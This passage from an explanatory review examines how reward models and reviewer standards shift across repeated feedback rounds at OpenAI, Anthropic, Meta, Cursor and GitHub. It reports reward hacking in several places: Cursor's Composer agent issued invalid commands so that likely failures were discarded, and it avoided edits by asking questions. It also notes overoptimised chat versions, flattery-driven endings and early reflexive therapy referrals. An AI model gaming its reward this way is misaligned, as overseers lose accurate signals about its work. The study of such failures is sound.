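Copying made the summaries more accurate. In samples of 30 summaries of each type, the researchers found 26 accurate for the Reddit posts and 29 for the news articles, compared with 6 of each from the original model. The researchers had told reviewers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying, and some reviewers seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Fresh labels kept the reward model close to the reviewers' choices, but those choices differed from the researchers'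 idea of a good summary. The experiment does not show whether reviewers took this shortcut from the start or came to rely on it as copied summaries became common.

### Larger batches and closer work with reviewers

Ziegler and colleagues decided against continuously collecting labels and updating the reward model and policy in future, because a bug in any of these processes would stop the whole system. Label quality was also hard to maintain over a long period. By the time Scale AI identified a poor reviewer, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model, and the researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after training. They proposed collecting labels in one large batch at a time, so that they could check them before use.

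Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. They call their method "offline", but they repeatedly collected labels on outputs from new policies, so by the definition used so far it is online collection in large batches. They trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels available at the time, as the total grew from about 11,000 to about 65,000. Roughly half of the comparisons added for the last generation were between two summaries from the same recently trained policy.

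The researchers also worked more closely with reviewers. New reviewers completed paid training, in which they compared some of their choices with the researchers' and read the researchers' reasons. Reviewers could ask questions in a shared chat room and received regular feedback. The researchers measured agreement throughout the project and dismissed the lowest performers. To expose ambiguous wording, they had reviewers write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post.

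In 2020, reviewers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of one set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so the reviewers were about as close to the researchers' judgment as another researcher would be. In the 2019 project, reviewers agreed with researchers 46 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries, and researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time. The 46 and 77 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because reviewers chose among four options in 2019 and between two in 2020, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 25 to 50 per cent. But reviewers were well below the researchers' own level of agreement in 2019 and reached it in 2020. Batching, training and dismissals all changed together, so the improvement cannot be credited to batching alone.

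Stiennon and colleagues also tested overoptimisation with human reviewers, two years before Gao and colleagues simulated it. They trained policies to different degrees against an earlier reward model and asked the reviewers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

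The automatic measure ROUGE lost its usefulness in a similar way. It agreed with reviewers about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human ones. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance level, even though the formula had not changed. The reward models still agreed with reviewers on these summaries 62 per cent of the time, close to the roughly 65 per cent agreement among researchers on the hardest comparisons.

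The larger reward model still overrated length after four batches of labels. Reviewers edited some summaries to improve them, and other people then compared the edited versions with the originals. When an improvement also made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues produced good summaries by training on large batches of labels, but they did not train a comparison policy on the same number of labels from the initial model, so it is unclear how much the repetition contributed. Later developers also worked in batches, including Meta, which collected comparisons weekly for its Llama 2 models. Continuous updating was much more efficient in later simulations by Asghari and colleagues, but their simulated reviewer never needed quality control, and the need for quality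 control was a major reason researchers abandoned continuous updating in 2019.

### Weekly retraining and very good answers

A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a 73 per cent chance of being preferred are preferred 73 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that a reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness was well calibrated overall. But accuracy fell when both answers in a pair had high scores, and they concluded that such models become less reliable at high scores. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because two very good answers usually have similar scores and are harder to rank. The researchers thought the rest came from having too few very good answers in the training data.

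They also tested reliability without collecting more labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two reward models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The test cannot reveal mistakes that both reward models share.

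Weekly retraining was meant to supply the missing data by having crowdworkers compare high-scoring answers from the best policy so far. Because training with human feedback makes a policy's answers less varied, Bai and colleagues deployed several versions at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training. This reduces the risk, described earlier, that a policy stops writing outputs that would reveal an error. It also let the researchers compare the versions.

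The researchers divided their data into three sets. The base set came from the initial model. For the rejection-sampled set, the initial model usually wrote 16 answers and a reward model picked the best. The online set came from policies that the researchers retrained each week. The final reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 74 per cent of held-out comparisons from the base set, 70 per cent from the rejection-sampled set and 67 per cent from the online set.

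These figures don't measure staleness, because the final model had trained on all three kinds of data. Bai and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small drop in the score gap between answers would be enough to cause it. If every pair had the same gap, a perfect model would be 74 per cent accurate at a gap of 1.05 and 67 per cent accurate at a gap of 0.71. Less consistent crowdworkers would also lower the accuracy. To measure staleness, the researchers would have needed to test a model trained only on the base set against the newer answers.

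Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from weekly retraining to earlier ones, but that policy was trained on about 20 per cent more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, using identical settings to train two policies of 52 billion parameters. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons in the base set, and the other from about 15,000 in each of the three sets, nearly the same total. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit did not come only from more labels.

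The test does not show how much of the gain came from the weekly policies. They supplied only a third of the mixed data, and the rejection-sampled answers might have produced much of the gain. A developer can collect those answers without retraining a policy each week.

The other explanation is that the reviewers' standards changed. The base comparisons were the oldest, and crowdworkers judged the two policies after the online data had been collected. Suppose the crowdworkers came to prefer shorter answers during the project. The mixed data would include some judgments made after that change, and the base data would not. The policy trained on the mixture would then win partly because some of its labels were newer, even if it had learned nothing from the newer answers.

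Fresh labels also help only if they include the comparisons that the reward model lacks. Earlier in the project, policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. To collect data on harmful answers, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two replies. These choices taught the policy what to avoid but included few thoughtful replies to difficult requests, and more labels of the same kind would not have supplied them. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply in future. The online set contained no harmfulness comparisons.

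### Why the predicted gain was too large

Crowdworkers who compared versions of the policy saved during training preferred the later ones, but by less than the reward model had predicted. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues traced a significant part of this gap to a change in the conversations rather than to overoptimisation.

During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had helped write. In the crowdworkers' tests, the two versions being compared wrote all the replies, and the crowdworkers responded as the conversation went on. The reward model's prediction therefore applied to different conversations from the ones the crowdworkers judged. When the researchers ran the reward model on the conversations from the tests, its estimates came closer to the crowdworkers' preferences.

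The researchers also checked whether the size of the reward model's scores was misleading. Suppose a reward model puts answer A 2 points above B, and B 2 points above C. The formula gives A an 88 per cent chance of beating B, B the same chance of beating C, and A a 98 per cent chance of beating C, but people may prefer A to C less often than that. To test for this, the researchers recalculated the Elo scores using only the reward model's choice of winner in each pair. This made little difference, so badly scaled scores were not the main cause.

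For memos, the equivalent would be a change in the supervisor's requests. If better drafts encourage her to give the agent harder assignments, a reward model tested on January's requests will predict higher marks than the agent earns in July, even if her standard stays the same. Reviewers can also change their requests when the policy hasn't changed. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and thought that experienced crowdworkers might have moved on to more unusual topics.

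### Checks on the reviewers themselves

None of the four papers describes asking reviewers to judge the same saved outputs again later. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5 per cent of their queries to five different people, which measures disagreement between reviewers rather than change over time. They also compared the current policy with the fixed original model throughout training, but a rising win rate could come from a better policy or from reviewers who had come to like its style.

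Stiennon and colleagues came closest to measuring standard drift. They worried about "labeler drift", a gradual change in reviewers' criteria as new people join and others gain practice. Some change was likely, because the researchers told reviewers in the instructions that they would learn to balance the different qualities of a summary through practice and feedback. In most batches, the researchers included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only to imitate them. Each side's win rate stayed roughly constant, within noise, though the paper gives no figures.

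The stable share suggests that the reviewers' priorities did not change much. If they had started to care much more about brevity, for example, the share would probably have changed. But the reviewers could have become stricter without affecting the result, because a side-by-side choice cancels any rise in standards that applies equally to both summaries. The check may also have missed modest changes in priorities. The training data pair human summaries with summaries from four successive versions of the imitating model, and only 438 of those pairs include the third version. A win rate based on 438 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the checks used these pairs, a shift of a few points between versions would have been hard to detect, and hard to separate from a change in the model.

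The researchers' supervision may have kept the reviewers steady, as monitoring seems to do for examiners. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, and their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Stable results from the closely managed project are therefore weak evidence about reviewers in Bai and colleagues' project. Agreement with researchers does not fully guard against drift either, because the researchers read the same improving outputs and their standards could rise too.

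To separate the effect of newer outputs from that of newer labels, Anthropic's researchers could have asked crowdworkers at the end of the project to judge 15,000 of the base comparisons again. They could then have trained three policies, each on 15,000 comparisons:

- base answers with their original labels;
- the same base answers with new labels;
- answers from the weekly policies, with labels collected at about the same time as the new ones.

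A difference between the first two policies would show the effect of changes in the crowdworkers, including turnover and practice, while a difference between the last two would show the value of the newer answers. At the pace of the online phase, the extra labelling would have taken about three and a half weeks.

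## Records from repeated production training

Companies that train models for their own products repeat the feedback cycle more often than researchers do, and some have published records of it. These records cover more rounds and far more judgments than the experiments described so far. But companies also change their prompts, reviewers and products between rounds, which makes it hard to tell what caused any particular shift in standards or outputs.

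### Fourteen weekly batches at Meta

The most detailed early record is *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches to train a chat model. Reviewers wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and chose the better one. They also rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used the comparisons to train a series of reward models and five successive versions of the policy.

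Before training each new version of its model, Meta collected judgments of outputs from the latest one. Touvron and colleagues write that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without these new judgments, and they cite earlier research. They held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. They could have used these to measure how each reward model did on later batches, but they report accuracy for the combined test sets. They also scored the policy with a second reward model trained on public data. The two models' scores had not diverged, and the researchers suggest that the frequent updates may have helped.

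The policy lost some of its earlier abilities despite new data. Meta trained the third version only on the best answers from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem.

Over the 14 weeks, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" verdicts rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" verdicts fell. Touvron and colleagues think this happened because the model improved, so reviewers more often had to choose between two equally good answers. But the material and the reviewers also changed over those weeks. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

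| | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,561 | 249,356 |
| Average length of the prompt | 25 | 32 |
| Average length of an answer | 159 | 259 |
| Average length of the whole example, with earlier conversation | 547 | 1,008 |

Prompts stayed short, but reviewers had much more to read. Meta also asked them to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones. New reviewers joined throughout, and existing ones became faster with practice.

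A reward model's measured accuracy falls as near-ties become more common, even if the model has not become stale. Meta's final helpfulness model predicted the reviewer's choice in 81 per cent of pairs where the reviewer called the chosen answer significantly better, 68 per cent where it was called better, 61 per cent where it was called slightly better, and 55 per cent of near-ties. Suppose these four groups make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of an early batch, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a late one. The same model's accuracy would be about 70 per cent on the early batch and 62 per cent on the late one. A larger share of near-ties may also partly explain why Anthropic found lower accuracy on its better answers.

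Meta kept much the same routine for its next models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained in six rounds and made the prompts more complex as the model improved. The reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far, while the DPO step used only the latest batches. If reviewers' priorities changed between rounds, the reward model would therefore reflect the change more slowly than the DPO data.

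### Fifteen versions of a social chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper, includes the comparison across batches that the Llama 2 paper lacks. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Meta wanted the model to be engaging, which is a different goal from writing accurate memos.

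Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

- Meta filtered recent conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and limited any one character to 3 per cent of the sample.
- Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. In the *static* data, they judged replies in saved conversations. In the *interactive* data, they chatted with the character and judged each reply as it came.
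- Reward models learned from these rankings, and separate models learned to predict users' behaviour, such as giving a thumbs up.
- Candidate models wrote several replies to recent prompts, and a reward model picked the best. Starting from Llama 3.1, the new policy learned to imitate the chosen replies and then trained further with reinforcement learning.
- Meta checked the result against earlier versions and, after the launch, ran a seven-day A/B test, in which it randomly assigned some users to the new version and others to the current one.

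The questions annotators answered changed during the project as users gave feedback, Meta added features such as image generation, and new faults appeared. The two questions that remained throughout were whether the model had wrongly refused a request and whether it had used a stock phrase. Nie and colleagues also say they kept the annotation guidelines consistent and adjusted them as little as possible. Both statements could be true if the changes mostly affected the additional questions and not the rankings. The reward models learned from the rankings, so any change in how annotators ranked replies would matter more than a change to the additional questions.

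### Testing old reward models on new batches

Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models, each trained on all the data up to its date, on four batches of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of choices in the static data that each model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
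|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each row shows one reward model's accuracy on the different batches. September's model was 72.5 per cent accurate on its own batch and 57.2 per cent on the next one, less than four weeks later. Each column shows the accuracy of different reward models on the same batch. On the December batch, accuracy was 61.9 per cent for November's model and 74.2 per cent for the model whose training data included that batch.

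The interactive data show the same pattern, with lower accuracy. Reward models were between 50 and 55 per cent accurate on batches they had not yet been trained on, barely better than guessing. The December model was 66.9 per cent accurate on its own batch.

The columns show that training on the December batch raised accuracy by 12 points. Near-ties therefore cannot explain the whole fall, because training would not have helped this much if the December comparisons had been too close to call. The earlier data lacked something that distinguished winners from losers in December. Part of the gain may come from details specific to that batch, such as similar conversations or the habits of particular annotators, which would not help the reward model with the next batch.

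Label noise is another reason to be cautious about the low figures, because it can hide much of what a reward model has learned. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised one reward model's accuracy from 67 to about 71 per cent on pairs where all three agreed, but by at most about 1 percentage point on labels from a single annotator. However, the December labels were equally noisy for both models compared above.

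September's model was no less accurate on December's batch than on October's, which suggests that each batch differed from September's in its own way. If outputs or standards had moved steadily in one direction, the model's accuracy should have kept falling. Meta released a new version of the policy between each batch and the next, and the version released before October's batch could add an image to a conversation on its own.

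Adding new data did little harm to accuracy on old batches. December's model was 74.2 per cent accurate on the September data, slightly better than September's model. Nie and colleagues conclude that labels from different periods did not conflict, which they attribute to consistent guidelines. Their result makes a general reversal of the annotators' preferences unlikely, because one reward model could not easily fit opposite choices about similar replies. But the reward model's input also included the character's description and the conversation. If those differed between periods, the model could have learned one standard for September's conversations and another for December's. A supervisor's reward model could do the same if her January and July memos covered different topics.

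### Gains in live tests and one failure

Nie and colleagues measured two kinds of engagement. *Breadth* is how regularly users engaged with the model during the week, on average, and *depth* is the average amount of engagement among those who used it at all. The table gives the change in each for the versions released after the launch. It also shows how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

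| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, users' prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

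The paper claims that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but breadth fell slightly for version 8, so the correct number is six. Both improvements are statistically significant for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14.

Version 12 is an example of overoptimisation in production. The reward model scored it higher than any other version on users' prompts, yet breadth did not improve and depth fell. Nie and colleagues then set a rule that the win rate should stay below 65 per cent, ideally near 60. They say later versions followed this rule, but version 14 reached 68 per cent and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well.

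The gap between the two win rates fits the record better. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The researchers also recommend watching for such a gap, though a single failure is too little evidence to set a threshold.

Both groups in an A/B test use the product in the same week, so a general rise in users' expectations affects both and largely cancels out, as it does in a side-by-side choice. Combining the results of successive tests is less reliable. Multiplying the eight changes in breadth gives a total gain of about 21 per cent, but this figure is accurate only if every early gain lasted and each test used the previous version as its baseline. A gain over August's model might matter less to users in March who have grown used to something better. Meta could have tested this by keeping a small random group on an old version throughout. Nie and colleagues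 caution that the growth in engagement on their chart did not come entirely from the models.

Another A/B test measured the value of fresh prompts. Starting from the same model, the researchers trained one policy on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Fresh prompts raised depth by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent. The test did not vary the age of the human judgments, so it does not show what fresh labels contribute. It does suggest that a memo-writing agent should be trained on the supervisor's current requests.

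Old conversations can also change a policy's style without any error in the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. New human judgments would not have removed this cause.

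### Learning from what users accept

Annotators are expensive, so some companies use feedback signals from users instead. Nie and colleagues found these signals too biased to use directly in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. They also often rewarded the final answer rather than the useful clarifying question that came before it, which taught the prediction model to favour long answers over questions. Meta used such signals only to help select replies for the policy to imitate.

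Another Meta team did train on user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chat model that had not trained on this reward, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions.

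This need not contradict the rapid loss of accuracy in the *CharacterFlywheel* table, because the two tests measure different things. Han and colleagues averaged thousands of scores for each version, which removes much of the error in individual predictions. Love reactions mainly reflect a positive tone, which may be easier to predict than which of two replies is more engaging. When the researchers trained policies on the score, reactions rose by 9.7 per cent at a low weight and 28 per cent at a higher one. Average helpfulness fell as the weight rose, and excessive training produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

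An Airbnb project is closer to the supervisor's situation. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 customer-support workers judged drafted replies during their normal work. For each case, they compared two drafts, recorded whether they used one and why, and flagged missing information. Collecting these judgments and training on them took weeks, compared with three months for the company's earlier process. After more than 5,000 cases, reviewers preferred the retrained model's replies in 60 per cent of comparisons and the original's in 33 per cent, and workers used 4.5 per cent more of the drafts.

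Retraining on a mixture of old and new data worked better than using only new data. It improved one measure of how well the system found relevant documents by 8 per cent on old cases and 4 per cent on recent ones. Old labels also helped in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues. But the relevance of documents is probably more stable than people's taste in writing.

The Airbnb team also found that workers' preference for a draft and their decision to use it carry different information. Training on clearly preferred drafts raised the helpfulness score from 0.69 to 0.77 but made the citations less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on the preferred drafts that workers had used, helpfulness was 0.72 and the citations were better than the original model's. A supervisor's record of which memos she sent could similarly help correct her first impressions.

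### Coding tools that update within hours

The fastest published cycles are in coding tools. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests a developer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Speed matters because the training method needs suggestions from the current policy, so each update requires new data.

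In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy should therefore show only suggestions with at least a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. If developers became stricter and the chance of their accepting some kind of edit fell from 30 to 20 per cent, the policy would learn to stop suggesting it. It would then collect no new evidence about edits of that kind, even if developers later changed their minds.

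The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model helped mainly by making fewer bad suggestions rather than by writing better ones.

GitHub reports a similar pattern for the next-edit suggestions in its Copilot tool. In A/B tests of three releases, the acceptance rate rose by 10, 23 and 27 per cent, while the rate at which the tool showed suggestions rose by 18 per cent in the first test and fell by 19 and 24 per cent in the other two. If both rates refer to the same kinds of editing session, accepted suggestions rose by about 30 per cent with the first release, did not change with the second, and fell by about 4 per cent with the third. A rising acceptance rate alone does not establish that a policy's writing has improved, because the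 policy may only be making fewer suggestions.

For these releases, GitHub used acceptances to decide which model to ship, and a large reasoning model judged suggestions during training. GitHub's developers regularly updated the reasoning model's criteria as they found new kinds of unhelpful edits. Between the second and third releases, they tested nearly 30 candidates, none good enough to replace the existing model.

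Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

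Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a low score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits.

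Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people who need working code will notice them. That is plausible for broken commands, but less convincing for faults that users like or don't notice, such as weak evidence in a confident memo. Frequent updates keep the training data current, but the data contain only what users reveal by their behaviour.

### What more near-ties could mean

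None of the faster cycles shows why reviewers in the Llama 2 record reported more near-ties. The answers may have been closer in quality, the reviewers may have changed how they judged, or the prompts may have changed and new reviewers joined.

The share of near-ties cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a reviewer says "unsure" whenever she perceives a gap of less than 0.5 points between two answers. If perceived gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, she says it 20 per cent of the time. This rises to 38 per cent if the answers become more alike and the standard deviation halves to 1. It also rises to 38 per cent if the answers stay the same but she now wants a gap of 1 point before naming a clear winner.

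Rising reviewer standards could have the same effect. Meta's form, unlike Chatbot Arena's, had no option for rejecting both answers, so a reviewer who found both unacceptable may have chosen "unsure". Harder prompts could also have this effect if reviewers could no longer tell which answer was correct.

Two findings support Touvron and colleagues' view that the answers had become closer, though neither is decisive. The policy improved over the period. In a separate evaluation, reviewers agreed less with one another when the two models had similar win rates, but that evaluation compared different pairs of models, not the same pair at different dates.

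The evidence that prompts became harder is also uncertain. Meta found that reward-model scores were lower for prompts from later batches. But training on comparisons determines only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Nie and colleagues also found that their reward models gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. Meta's examples nearly doubled in length, which could partly explain the lower scores. Still, Meta asked reviewers for harder prompts, so some increase in difficulty is likely.

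Three tests would separate the explanations. The table shows what each should find if only one of them were true.

| Test | Outputs have converged | Standards have moved | Prompts or reviewers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original reviewers judge saved early pairs again | Same verdicts | More near-ties or different winners | Same verdicts |
| One group judges pairs from early and late policies, on the same prompts and in the same week | More near-ties in the late pairs | No difference | No difference |
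| The early reward model predicts new labels for the saved pairs, from the original reviewers | Same accuracy as before | Lower accuracy if priorities have changed | Same accuracy as before |

Developers could also give the saved pairs to newer reviewers to measure how much turnover contributes. They could report accuracy separately for each level of preference in every batch, which would remove the effect of a growing share of near-ties.

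Nie and colleagues publish accuracy by batch, but neither they nor the accounts from Cursor and GitHub include repeated judgments of unchanged replies. Meta's routine for Llama 2 came closer, because each new batch included answers from both the newest model and the one before it. Touvron and colleagues describe this as a way to check, without extra work, that the new version was not worse. They could also have used it to see whether reviewers' verdicts on the older model changed between batches, although the prompts were new each time.

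Meta could have repeated old judgments with little extra work. In the last week, 2,500 saved pairs would have made up 1 per cent of the batch and been enough to estimate the share of near-ties with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.
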